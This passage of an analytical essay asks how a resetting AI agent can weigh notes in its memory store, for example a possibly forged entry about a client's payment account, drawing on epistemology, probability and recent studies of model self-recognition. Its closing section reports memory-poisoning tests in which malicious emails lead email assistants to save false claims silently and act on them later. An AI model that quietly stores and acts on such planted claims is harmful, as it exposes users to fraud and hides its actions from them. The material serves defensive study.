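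An older version of the model may have had the same aims as the current one but different abilities. An entry such as "This file can't be converted automatically" may have been true for the older version but false for its successor. The newer version may also know less about the older one's habits than about its own. On the other hand, if the two versions make different mistakes, their agreement is better confirmation than one version's agreement with itself. How much better depends on how much their training overlapped, which the agent may be unable to find out.

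## Whether an agent can check its notes from within

A resetting agent forgets its earlier checks, so it has to look up their results in the same store it is trying to assess. Suppose it finds an entry that reads, "Went through the 40 older entries on Friday and found no errors." If this is true, the payment entry, which is one of the 40, is probably reliable. But a fraudster who could plant the payment entry could have planted this one too.

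### Marking one's own work

An agent that relies on its notes to show that the notes are reliable is doing what philosophers call bootstrapping. In a paper from 2000, Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows and has never checked whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for a month, she decides that the gauge is very reliable. She has learned nothing about the gauge, because a broken one would have passed the same test.

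An agent can easily make the same mistake. It reads in its notes that the March invoice is due on Friday and believes it. When it later reviews its notes, it marks that entry correct because the entry matches what it believes. If it reviews fifty entries this way, it will mark them all correct, even if some are false.

The error is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 5 is fairly good evidence for the claim, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. Roxanne was certain to get a perfect score whether or not her gauge worked, so the ratio is 1, and an agent likewise learns nothing about its notes from a test they could not fail.

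Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem threatens any view on which we can learn from a source before we have reason to think it reliable. He imagines that his son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop might be white and lit by red lights. It would be absurd to reassure the boy by reasoning that the table looks red, so it is red, so it can't be a white table under red lights. Yet if we may believe the table is red just because it looks red, it's not obvious which step is wrong.

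Trusting notes by default is a view of this kind, and reductionists can fairly say that they avoid the problem by never letting Roxanne believe her gauge in the first place. But a defender of the default can say that Roxanne may believe each reading without counting it as a success for the gauge. I may take a stranger's directions on trust, but until I have followed them I can't conclude that she knows the town well. Likewise, an agent might be entitled to believe the entry about the tests without being entitled to count it as a success for the store.

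### A past made five minutes ago

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that remembering an event doesn't logically guarantee that it took place. His example, which he didn't expect anybody to believe, was that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. Logic doesn't rule this out, and old letters and fossils wouldn't refute it, since they would be five minutes old too.

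This is only a puzzle for people, but part of it routinely applies to a resetting agent. The agent's session did begin a few minutes ago, and a developer could write six months of dated entries in an afternoon. An agent that reasons "I have notes going back to January, so I have worked here since January" could be wrong in a way that human employees are not.

But the agent also has an answer that people don't. Russell's hypothesis covers the whole world, so there is nowhere to look for evidence against it, but an invented store is only one folder, and the agent can look outside it. If the firm has really been paying this client since January, the bank has a record, and there are emails on a server that the store's author may not control. The agent can compare its notes with these records or with how things are now. If it runs the tests from a subfolder and they pass, the entry about them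 is wrong. Since the notes could have failed such a check, passing it is some evidence that they are true.

A random spot check is better at detecting widespread errors than a single false entry. Suppose the agent picks ten of a store's 200 entries at random and finds them all correct. If 40 of the 200 were false, it would have had only about a one in ten chance of this result, so it can be fairly confident that the store isn't full of mistakes. But if only one entry were false, the agent would have had a 95% chance of missing it. An agent that trusts the whole store after such a check could therefore accept a lie that a fraudster had planted among accurate entries. It would be better to check the entries that could do the most harm, but those often record past events, such as a client's approval, which the agent can't reproduce by running something.

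The agent also has knowledge from training, which people with access to the store can't edit. For example, it knows that a German bank account number in the international format has 22 characters. If the payment entry gave a German account number with 20, the agent would know something was wrong without asking anyone. But it won't have learned in training which account this client uses, so this check won't catch a competent fraudster, who will give a real account number.

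An agent can often check its notes without relying on the memory store, even though it can't vouch for its own reading and reasoning without using them. Foley makes the second point about people's minds in general, and William Alston made it about the senses in the 1980s. Roxanne can't test her eyesight without using her eyes, but she should still check the fuel level by putting a dipstick in the tank.

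### When entries agree

An agent that can't check its entries against anything outside its store might still be reassured to find that they fit together. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defended trust in memory this way in 1946. He compared memories to witnesses who are individually not very reliable but who tell the same detailed story without having spoken to each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false. So Lewis thought that each memory needs only a little credibility of its own, and that agreement with other memories can supply the rest.

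Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), used probability theory to work out when this is true. Here, reports are independent if they are connected only through the facts. Once you know whether the client approved the account, learning that one report exists doesn't make the others any more or less likely.

Suppose the store has three entries according to which the client approved account X. If the client did approve it, each entry had a 50% chance of being written. If not, each had a 10% chance, perhaps because of a misread email. Each entry alone then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent, the ratios multiply:

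(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.125 / 0.001 = 125

Suppose that one writer composed all three entries to agree, so that they appear together or not at all. The chance of finding all three is 50% if the client approved the account and 10% if not, so the ratio for the whole set is only 5. If the agent initially put the odds of approval at 1 to 10, three independent entries would make it about 93% confident that the client approved, while three entries from one writer would make it only about 33% confident.

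The agent usually won't know which situation it is in, and even a small suspicion does a lot of damage. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in ten that a single writer composed all three entries, whether or not the client approved the account. The ratio is then:

(0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1625 / 0.0109 ≈ 15

A 10% doubt about whether the entries are independent removes almost nine-tenths of the evidence. Three independent mistakes would be a one-in-a-thousand event, so if the entries are false, one writer far more likely produced them all. Three entries might even be weaker evidence than one, since an honest agent rarely has a reason to record the same approval three times, and a fraudster might.

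Agreement among entries also adds no support if each entry is as likely to appear when it is false as when it is true. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of them still multiply to 1. Lewis accepted this, so he thought each memory needed some initial credibility. Olsson, Bovens and Hartmann showed that even when reports are independent and equally reliable, no general measure of how well they fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true.

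Agreement on details is good evidence against some kinds of mistake. If two people separately typed the same 22-character account number, they almost certainly typed it correctly, because otherwise they would have had to make the same slip. But the numbers would also match if one entry was copied from the other, or if both came from the same fraudulent email.

The agent should count the separate routes by which information could have reached its memory, because there may be far fewer routes than entries. A bookkeeper's note of a phone call and a bank record of an earlier payment are two routes, but five sessions' summaries of one email are only one, even if they use different words. Agreement among those summaries is also weak evidence that the email was read correctly, since sessions of the same model tend to misread the same emails.

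### Defending answers one never gave

If the agent could recognise the entries it had written, it would at least know when two of them had the same author. An experiment in Sweden suggests that people are less reliable at recognising their own answers on a form they have just filled in than most would probably expect.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements on a clipboard survey, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a paper slip carrying some of the statements stuck to a patch of glue there and came off, exposing the same statements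 with their meaning reversed. The experimenter then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now meant the opposite of what they had originally meant.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the reversed answers. Three raters, who didn't know the original answers, read transcripts of what participants said, and 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed about a third of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who did notice generally thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and hardly anyone suspected that the form had been altered.

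Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then justified their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some of them praised features that only the rejected face had.

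The survey form was genuine and the ratings were the participants' own, but the words beside the ratings had been changed. A clever attacker could tamper with a memory store in much the same way, for example by changing only the account number in a real entry. The participants even had an advantage over the agent, because they had formed the opinions themselves minutes before.

The experiment tested moral opinions, which may be unusually flexible, and Hall and colleagues suggest that people could be open to either side of a hard question. A bookkeeper would perhaps be quicker to spot a wrong account number, but she would do so by remembering the right one, and the agent doesn't remember it. The experiment also gives the agent a reason to be careful about its own explanations. If you ask it why it approved account X, it may well give a sensible answer, but being able to justify a note is very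 weak evidence of having written it.

People can also have the opposite problem, in which an accurate memory feels like someone else's. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient, R.B., who suffered a head injury when a car hit him on his bicycle. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life in detail, and other people confirmed that the events had happened, but the memories didn't feel like his. He said that recalling a childhood day at the beach was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation." The feeling of ownership came back over about eight months, one memory at a time and in no order he could make out.

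Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, objects that it isn't plausible to describe R.B.'s memories as ordinary ones lacking only the sense of being his. She may be right, but his memories were still accurate both when they felt foreign and after they felt like his own, so the feeling was a poor guide to their accuracy.

R.B. says he never really doubted that the events were part of his life, perhaps because the memories fitted a continuous pattern leading up to the present. This is Lewis's argument in practice. R.B. could reasonably rely on it because nobody had been able to write memories into his head, but an agent can't assume that nobody has been able to write to its store.

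### Whether a model knows its own writing

Language models might do better than people, since they are very good at noticing patterns in text. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, defines self-recognition as recognising one's own traces without remembering making them, which is the ability a resetting agent would need.

Until recently, models were bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models each wrote 100 texts, and then every model was asked about all 1,000. When asked whether they had written each text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500 words, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten, they did about as well as guessing. For the longer texts,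 almost 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, apparently because they associated good writing with those families.

A year later, the best models can do much more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked other models who had written each one, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But it named the exact model only once in 1,792 attempts on texts by models released in 2026. Success depended on how long the model that wrote the text had been public, so a new model may be especially poor at telling its own writing from that of older models in its family.

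This is impressive, but it doesn't help the agent much. Knowing that some version of Claude wrote the payment entry wouldn't show that one of the agent's own earlier sessions wrote it, because the supplier's agent may also run on Claude, and a fraudster can use Claude for a small fee. The agent could even be wrong about which company's model wrote the entry. Fable 5.2 attributed nearly all the texts by two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude.

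The agent might find it easier to tell people's notes from a model's. Desai and colleagues found that the best models almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. But the documents in that test averaged about 750 words, and the payment entry has only eight. Recognising the particular bookkeeper would be even harder unless she has published a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as completely unknown to it.

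It isn't clear how well models can recognize their own short, plain notes, since a line about which folder to use leaves little room for style. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) tested models on classical Chinese poetry, whose strict forms also leave a writer little freedom. One model, Doubao Seed-1.6, detected only 16% of its own poems as machine-written, but 37% of GPT-4.1's.

However, in *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states as the model read news summaries of only one or two sentences. The classifier separated the model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly. But a developer would have to build the classifier, since a model can't inspect its own internal states in that way. Ardoin and colleagues also didn't test whether the classifier could distinguish a model's ordinary summaries from another model's,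 which the agent would need if the fraudster used AI.

### What the agent loses at a reset

Within a single conversation, a model can draw on more than the text. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

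Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with bread to the model's internal states at the point where it had been reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared didn't have this effect. So the model seems to judge whether it meant a word partly from its internal states just before the word. Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable and that failures of introspection are still the norm.

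Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B. When asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, the model compared the answer with a plan it had stored while reading the question. They also found a less deliberate kind of recognition, in which each of five models continued its own text more confidently than the other four models' text.

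A resetting agent can't check an old note against its earlier intentions, because those were in internal states that disappeared with the session. The agent's gain in confidence on its own text might survive a reset, since it depends on the text. But Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test agents that read files, and they say they don't know what happens when a model's own writing alternates with other material. Text written by someone else could also raise the model's confidence if it suits the model.

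There is also evidence that models rely on labels to identify their own text. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, the developer's instructions or the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 openly available models the same text under each of these labels. In 13 of the models, internal activity distinguished the text when it had the model's own label, and seven of those also answered that they had written it. It made no difference who had really written the text. By editing this internal activity, the researchers could make a model answer that it hadn't written a message with its own label, or that it had written one with the user's.

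An agent normally receives a note from its memory store as the result of a file request, not labeled as the model's own message. If file contents work like the messages in this study, the agent's genuine notes would look foreign to it. Software that pasted old notes into the conversation as the model's earlier replies might get the agent to accept all of them, including the forged ones. The agent probably wouldn't object. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that, when asked, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of altered replies that went against its preferences, with no false alarms, but that models almost never raised the matter unprompted.

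Even an agent that could recognise its own notes perfectly would still be left with the mistakes it made in writing them. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), AI assistants chatted with users about everyday matters, such as organising a garage, and in each chat the user made one passing remark. The assistants then wrote notes for later use. In 78% to 100% of the notes, depending on the model, the assistant recorded the remark as a lasting trait of the user. Nobody had tampered with these notes, so each assistant would have been right to recognise its own.

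### Secret marks, signatures and logs

The agent can't recognise its notes reliably, and marking them doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with access to the store has whatever the next session needs to check the mark. Suppose Monday's session ends every entry with the code word "heron". Tuesday's session has forgotten the word and has to look it up in the store, the only place Monday's session could have left it. Anyone who can read the store can copy the word, and anyone who can write there can replace it. The same problem arises if the agent stores a fingerprint of each entry (a short string computed from the text, which changes if the text does), because an attacker can change the entry and compute a new fingerprint.

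So the secret has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. With a digital signature, software outside the store holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code fits the text, but can't produce a valid code for a different text. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but the agent has to get it from somewhere other than the store, or an attacker could replace it with their own.

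Even a valid signature doesn't show that the store is complete. Suppose the client closed account X in May, and Monday's session recorded this in a signed entry. An attacker who can't forge signatures could still delete that entry and leave the older approval, whose signature remains valid.

An append-only log exposes deleted or altered records because each new record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and tampering with an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone also has to keep the latest fingerprint outside an attacker's reach, or the attacker could cut off the end of the log or rebuild all of it. The agent can then check which key signed each record, what order the records were made in, and whether anyone has removed or changed any of them.

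An agent that checks signatures still has to trust the software that does the checking and whoever keeps the keys. Anyone who can write an entry can include the words "signature verified", so the result has to reach the agent by a route that entries can't imitate. Checking signatures reduces the circularity without removing it, because the agent now relies on one piece of software and the people who run it instead of everyone who can get text into the store.

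The payment entry could still be false, because the software also signs false claims copied from emails. A signature might even do harm if the agent takes "verified" to mean that someone has checked the claim.

A log is more useful if it also records what the agent was reading when it wrote each entry. Some researchers are building systems that track this automatically. In Tuesday's session, the agent could then trace the payment entry to an email from an address the client had never used. It still couldn't tell for certain whether the client had approved account X, but it could see that the entry was based only on that email and that it should call the client on the old number.

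## How to weigh an entry with an unknown author

Until the agent reaches the client, it has to decide how much to believe the payment entry without knowing who wrote it. It can do this by considering everyone who might have written the entry and how likely each was to do so.

### Averaging over the possible writers

When the agent doesn't know who wrote an entry, both of the probabilities in its likelihood ratio, one if the claim is true and one if it is false, are averages over the possible writers:

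LR = [Σ wᵢ × P(E | H, i)] / [Σ wᵢ × P(E | not H, i)]

H is the claim, E is the presence of the entry, and wᵢ is the chance that writer i was the one with access to the store. P(E | H, i) is how likely that writer was to leave this entry if the claim is true. The agent should set wᵢ before considering what the entry says, or it will count the content twice. It then multiplies its prior odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio.

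In this example with invented numbers, clients rarely change accounts, so before opening its store the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the client has approved account X. If the client has approved it, an honest writer records this 90% of the time. If the client hasn't, an honest writer records an approval by mistake 0.1% of the time. When every possible writer is honest, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The prior odds of 2 to 98 become 1,800 to 98, so the agent can be about 95% confident in the entry.

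Now add a 2% chance that the writer was a forger, who would write this entry 90% of the time whether or not it is true:

- If the claim is true: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.9
- If the claim is false: 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.01898

The ratio falls from 900 to about 47, and the agent's confidence falls from 95% to about 49%.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a 2% suspicion. Among 100,000 firms in this position, the client has approved the account at 2,000, and 1,800 of those have the entry. At the other 98,000, honest mistakes produce about 96 false entries and forgers produce 1,764, which brings the total to 3,660 entries. Forgers had access at only one firm in fifty, but they wrote about half of the entries because real approvals of account X are also rare. In *Of Miracles*, Hume recommends asking whether it is more likely that a witness is lying or mistaken than that the event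 happened. Here it is slightly more likely, since about 1,860 of the 3,660 entries are false.

Averaging the writers' separate ratios would understate the forger's effect. An honest writer's ratio is 900 and the forger's is 1, so the weighted average is 882. But honest writers make false entries so rarely that a few forgers can produce nearly all of them. For the same reason, more care by the honest writers would hardly help. Even if they never made a mistake, the agent's confidence would rise only to just over 50%.

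For the entry about the tests, keep the same prior, the same honest writer and the same 2% chance of a forger. (A 2% prior is too low for a claim like this, but it makes the comparison fair.) A forger has no use for this entry, so he writes it only 0.1% of the time, whether or not it is true:

- If the claim is true: 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.88202
- If the claim is false: 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.001

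The ratio is about 882, and the agent's confidence stays near 95%. Finding this entry reduces the chance that a forger wrote it from 2% to about 0.1%, since a forger would probably have written something else.

### Who would want it believed?

The two results differ only because a forger is much more likely to write one entry than the other. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made a similar comparison two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Someone draws a number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that it was 79. If a lying witness is equally likely to name any wrong number, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79 and would therefore name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace notes that the bet also makes the witness more likely to announce 79 when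 it really is drawn, but this can't raise the probability above 10/121, or about 8%.

When the agent doesn't know who wrote an entry, it should ask who would want it believed if it were false, and whether they could have got it into the store. This usually matters more than whether the agent wrote the entry itself. Suppose a log proves that the agent wrote the payment entry, but there is a 2% chance that a fraudster had emailed it the claim, and the agent saves such claims 90% of the time. The email's sender then takes the forger's place in the calculation, and the answer is still 49%. But the agent can be 95% confident in the entry about the tests without knowing who wrote it.

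Knowing who wrote an entry does help when it rules out people with a motive to falsify it. If the agent wrote the payment entry and had no access to email or anything else an outsider could write, the answer goes back to 95%.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) discusses a model by Bovens and Hartmann that works in much the same way. In it, a source is either perfectly reliable or makes its report with a fixed probability regardless of the truth, by default one half. If a memory system used one half for every entry and kept the other numbers above, its confidence would be about 62% in both examples, which is too high for the payment and too low for the tests.

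### When to act, and when to check

How confident the agent needs to be depends on what it could gain or lose. Suppose acting on a true claim gains G, acting on a false one loses L, and doing nothing costs nothing. If the claim has probability p, acting is worthwhile on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as:

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose the invoice is for €10,000, with a 1% discount for paying today. Paying into the right account saves €100, and paying a thief loses €10,000. The loss is 100 times the gain, so the agent needs to be about 99% sure the account is right. It shouldn't pay at 49%, or even at 95%, where it would lose about €405 on average. So the payment entry isn't enough to act on, even if the agent is certain that nobody forged it.

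If following the entry about the tests saves five minutes when the entry is right and wastes five when it is wrong, the agent only needs to be more than 50% sure it is right.

Laplace applied the same idea to criminal trials. He thought a court should convict when the proof is strong enough that citizens have less to fear from wrongful convictions than from the crimes that would follow if the guilty went free. He added that people naturally demand stronger proof for the death penalty than for a few months' detention.

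The rule seems to have a loophole, because the more an entry promises, the less confident the agent needs to be. A forger could exploit this by writing, "The client will give us €1 million if we pay into account X today." Laplace discusses an extreme case, Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of infinitely many happy lives is worth acting on. He answers that a liar would choose the largest promise available, so a larger promise is less likely to be true. In his calculation, the probability falls about as fast as the promised value rises, so the expected benefit stops growing.

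The agent can also check before it decides. Suppose a call to the client costs €5 of somebody's time and settles the matter. At 49% confidence, the agent wouldn't otherwise pay, so the call gives it a 49% chance of saving €100, which is worth €49. If its confidence p were already high enough to pay, the call would instead be worth the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p) × €10,000. The call is therefore worth making whenever the agent's confidence is between 5% and 99.95%, a range so wide that the agent hardly needs to estimate the probability first.

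Checking the entry about the tests is less worthwhile. Running the tests from another folder takes five minutes and, at 95% confidence in the entry, saves only about 15 seconds on average, so the agent should run them from the root folder.

A check is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. To get from 49% to 99%, the agent needs new evidence with a ratio of a little over 100. Rereading the fraudster's email doesn't provide this, and neither does a reply from the same address. But suppose that on a number the firm already had, the client would confirm a real approval 99% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time. The ratio is then 990, and a "yes" makes the agent about 99.9% confident. (Other entries in the store help only if they reached it by independent routes.)

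### Do the stakes change what to believe?

The calculation separates the agent's confidence in the entry from the confidence it needs to act. Some philosophers think the stakes also affect belief, including Christopoulos and Bräuer (2018, *Looking beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism*), though the two explain this differently.

Bräuer compares two people who ask for information. Bob is meeting friends for a beer and asks a passer-by for the time. He may simply believe the answer. Nadja, a surgeon, has to choose a procedure for a patient with a serious heart defect and has time to think it over. She asks a colleague, Peter, which procedure is most promising. Bräuer thinks she isn't justified in believing Peter unless she has reason to think he is especially competent, even if nothing about his answer seems suspicious.

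In his account, people who state something as a fact must have good enough grounds for it. The standard has to be fairly high because speakers often don't know what their hearers will do with the information, but if it were extremely high, people could rarely tell each other anything. Bob may presume that the normal standard is good enough for him, but Nadja needs to know either that Peter understands how much depends on his answer or that he is an expert.

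This fits memory stores well in one way, because a session that saves a note usually doesn't know what later sessions will use it for. Monday's session might have noted the client's account to keep the address book complete, and checked it less carefully than it would have before sending €10,000.

However, one of Nadja's two possible reasons doesn't help when the author is unknown. Peter's understanding of the stakes reassures her because she assumes he is honest. A fraudster also knows how much depends on the payment entry, and writes it for that reason. Bräuer, who deals with lying separately, thinks a hearer loses the default right to believe if she has a concrete reason to think the speaker has a motive to deceive. But the agent doesn't know who the speaker is, so it has to consider everyone who might have had a motive.

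The main objection to Bräuer is that Nadja may well be justified in believing Peter but not in operating on the basis of that belief. He replies that we often criticise people's actions by criticising the beliefs behind them. If the operation failed and Nadja had to defend herself in court, she would have to explain why she believed Peter, and "I had no reason not to" would sound feeble.

That is true, but the court could accept that she was right to be 95% sure and still blame her for operating when she could easily have become surer. Bob might be 95% sure of the time and not need to ask anyone else. The action threshold explains both cases without assuming that the stakes affect how well Peter's answer supports Nadja's belief.

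A resetting agent also has a practical reason to separate believing an entry from acting on it, because later sessions may use its recorded beliefs for other purposes. Suppose one session has to make a €10 payment, decides it can believe the entry because so little is at stake, and writes "The client uses account X." The next session, with €10,000 to pay, could mistake this note for an established fact.

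Still, high stakes can be evidence against an entry. Large payments attract fraudsters, so the agent should believe the payment entry less. Nobody gains by misleading Nadja about heart surgery, so the danger to her patient gives her no similar reason to think Peter is wrong. The disagreement may be partly about the word "believing". If it means treating a question as settled and no longer looking into it, Bräuer is right that the stakes should affect when she does so.

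### Default trust as a starting number

In the calculation, reductionists and anti-reductionists differ over where the agent may get its starting numbers. An anti-reductionist lets it presume, without evidence, that whoever writes in its store is probably honest and competent, and revise this if something counts against it. A reductionist wants it to have learned from experience how often such writers are honest and how often they are right. Neither view comes with a particular number, but it is possible to see how much the number matters:

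| Chance that the writer was a forger | Confidence in the payment entry | Confidence in the entry about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 95% |
| 2% | 49% | 95% |
| 10% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 4% | 90% |

Which view is right hardly matters for the entry about the tests, because even an agent that thought the writer was as likely as not to be a forger could be 90% confident in it. The agent's initial estimate of the writer's honesty matters a great deal for the payment entry, but most anti-reductionists would agree that what the agent knows about fraud is a reason not to simply presume that this writer is honest. The choice between the two views is more likely to matter in practice for entries that somebody might have a reason to forge, when the agent has little idea whether anyone would.

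The *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) design gives every agent that writes to the memory the maximum trust score, 1.0, by default. Good behaviour raises an agent's score slightly, and bad behaviour lowers it by somewhat more. The software stops an agent from writing or deleting anything once its score falls below 0.3. Under the published formula, a new agent that drew a warning for every entry would reach that point after 27 warnings. This is reasonable protection against a careless agent, but a malicious one might need only one entry to do harm.

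### When nobody knows the forgery rate

The 2% chance of a forger was invented, and a real agent may have no good way to estimate it, partly because it is hard to decide which entries to count. Faulkner (1998), in *Conspiracies and Lyes*, discusses Coady's example of the report "There is a sick lion in Taronga Park Zoo." It could count as a medical report, a geographical report or a report that something exists, and each class may have a different record of accuracy. The payment entry likewise belongs with all entries in this store, with entries about money, and with entries that name a new account. Forgeries might be very rare in the first class and fairly common in the last. The last class is the narrowest and most relevant, but it has the fewest examples to estimate from.

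An agent has to check many entries before its experience can rule out rare forgeries. If one payment entry in a thousand were forged, an agent that checked 3,000 of them, more than most firms will ever have to check, would still have a 5% chance of finding no forgery.

When nobody has checked a source's past reports against what happened, people can still judge the source by how well its reports fit what they already believe. Merdes and colleagues examine models that do this, revising belief in the claim and trust in the source together. This approach is often sensible, but it can fail badly when the memory store already contains a forgery. If a forged entry has convinced the agent that the client uses account X, an honest note naming the real account, Y, will make the agent trust the note's writer less.

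The agent can often decide without knowing how common forgers are by asking how common they would have to be to change its decision. In the example, the agent would be only 95% confident even if there were no forgers, which isn't enough for it to pay based on the entry alone. For the entry about the tests, the chance of a forger would have to be about 95% before the agent's confidence fell below one half. This second result depends on forgers having little interest in such entries, which might change if they knew how the agent decides what to trust.

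### Forgers who know the rule

The chance that a forger writes a particular entry depends partly on how the agent treats entries of that kind. If the agent calls the client only about payments over €1,000, a fraudster who knows this will ask for €990. If it never questions notes about tests, he may plant one instead.

A sign of honesty that is easy to fake stops being useful once a forger knows the agent looks for it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that estimated each claim's reliability from its wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered the estimate, and phrases such as "confirmed" raised it. False claims that Singh had deliberately worded to sound authoritative got an average reliability of 0.96, while hedged claims got 0.25. Because Singh wrote the claims, the test doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed, but it does show that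 a writer can control a claim's score through its wording.

A good track record is harder to fake, but a patient forger can build one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses cases in which one person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other person benefits from being reliable for a while, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. A fraudster with access to the store could write thirty accurate notes about folders before adding a false one about a bank account. Those thirty notes are evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest writer was more likely than a fraudster to produce them.

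Singh's solution is to limit how far the agent can trust a claim by how far it trusts the channel that delivered it. A web page then can't become as credible as the bookkeeper just by sounding confident. The drawback is that true information also arrives through untrusted channels. When Singh sent correct updates through a low-trust channel, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. An agent with this rule might keep using an old account number after the client had emailed the new one.

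The agent's designers have to judge a rule by its results across all the entries it will apply to, not just by whether it would have caught a particular forgery. Those entries include honest ones and the ones forgers will write in response to the rule. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) gives a good reason to count both trusted forgeries and wrongly discounted honest entries. Researchers usually measure how often attacks succeed, which doesn't show how much a defence reduces a memory's usefulness when nobody is attacking. A low success rate could mean that the memory resisted the attack or that the attack left it useless.

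By this standard, always calling the client before paying into a new account is a good policy. It works even if the fraudster knows about it, because he can't easily answer calls to the client's old phone number. At €5 a call, it saves money if more than one new account in 2,000 would otherwise cost the firm €10,000.

Once the firm always calls, though, fraudsters may stop trying. After a few hundred calls in which every client says yes, the calls will look like a waste of money. An agent that estimated the forgery rate from this record would conclude that it could safely stop calling, which would give the fraudsters a reason to come back. The agent needs to know how many forgeries there would be if it didn't call, and it can't learn this from the record while it calls every time.

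## What tests of AI agents with stored memory show

A firm that checks every new account never learns how many forgeries it would otherwise have paid. Researchers can get around part of this problem by planting false entries. Because they know which entries are false, they can measure how often an agent saves a false claim and how often it acts on one. They can't measure how often real attackers try this, because the researchers set the number of attempts in the test.

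### From the inbox to the memory store

The payment entry got into the store because the agent read a fraudulent email and saved its claim. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens to assistants that manage a user's email. Each test put one malicious email among ordinary ones in a working mail account. The attack succeeded if the agent saved the false claim, gave the user no sign that it had, and acted on the claim in a later session, when the email was no longer in its context.

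Across 56 test cases, when the assistant checked the inbox on a schedule as background work, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against an assistant called OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against one built with Anthropic's software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had just asked the assistant to check the inbox, the rates were 75% and 48%.

These rates are for a skilled attacker. The researchers trained a model to write the emails, and cruder emails that just asked the agent to quietly save the claim never got GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 to save a false entry. The researchers also kept only 108 of their 200 original cases, those in which the false claim changed a GPT-5.4 agent's behaviour when they put it straight into memory. Newer models may resist better. With a user present, Sonnet 4.5 saved 93% of the false claims and Sonnet 4.6 saved 52%, and OpenAI and Anthropic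 have both released stronger models since.

In a further test, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done:

| Agent | Saved the claim: normally | Saved the claim: asked to report | Attack succeeded: normally | Attack succeeded: asked to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 95% | 68% | 75% | 2% |
| Hermes (another assistant) with GPT-5.4 | 93% | 88% | 52% | 4% |
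| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 95% | 71% | 20% |
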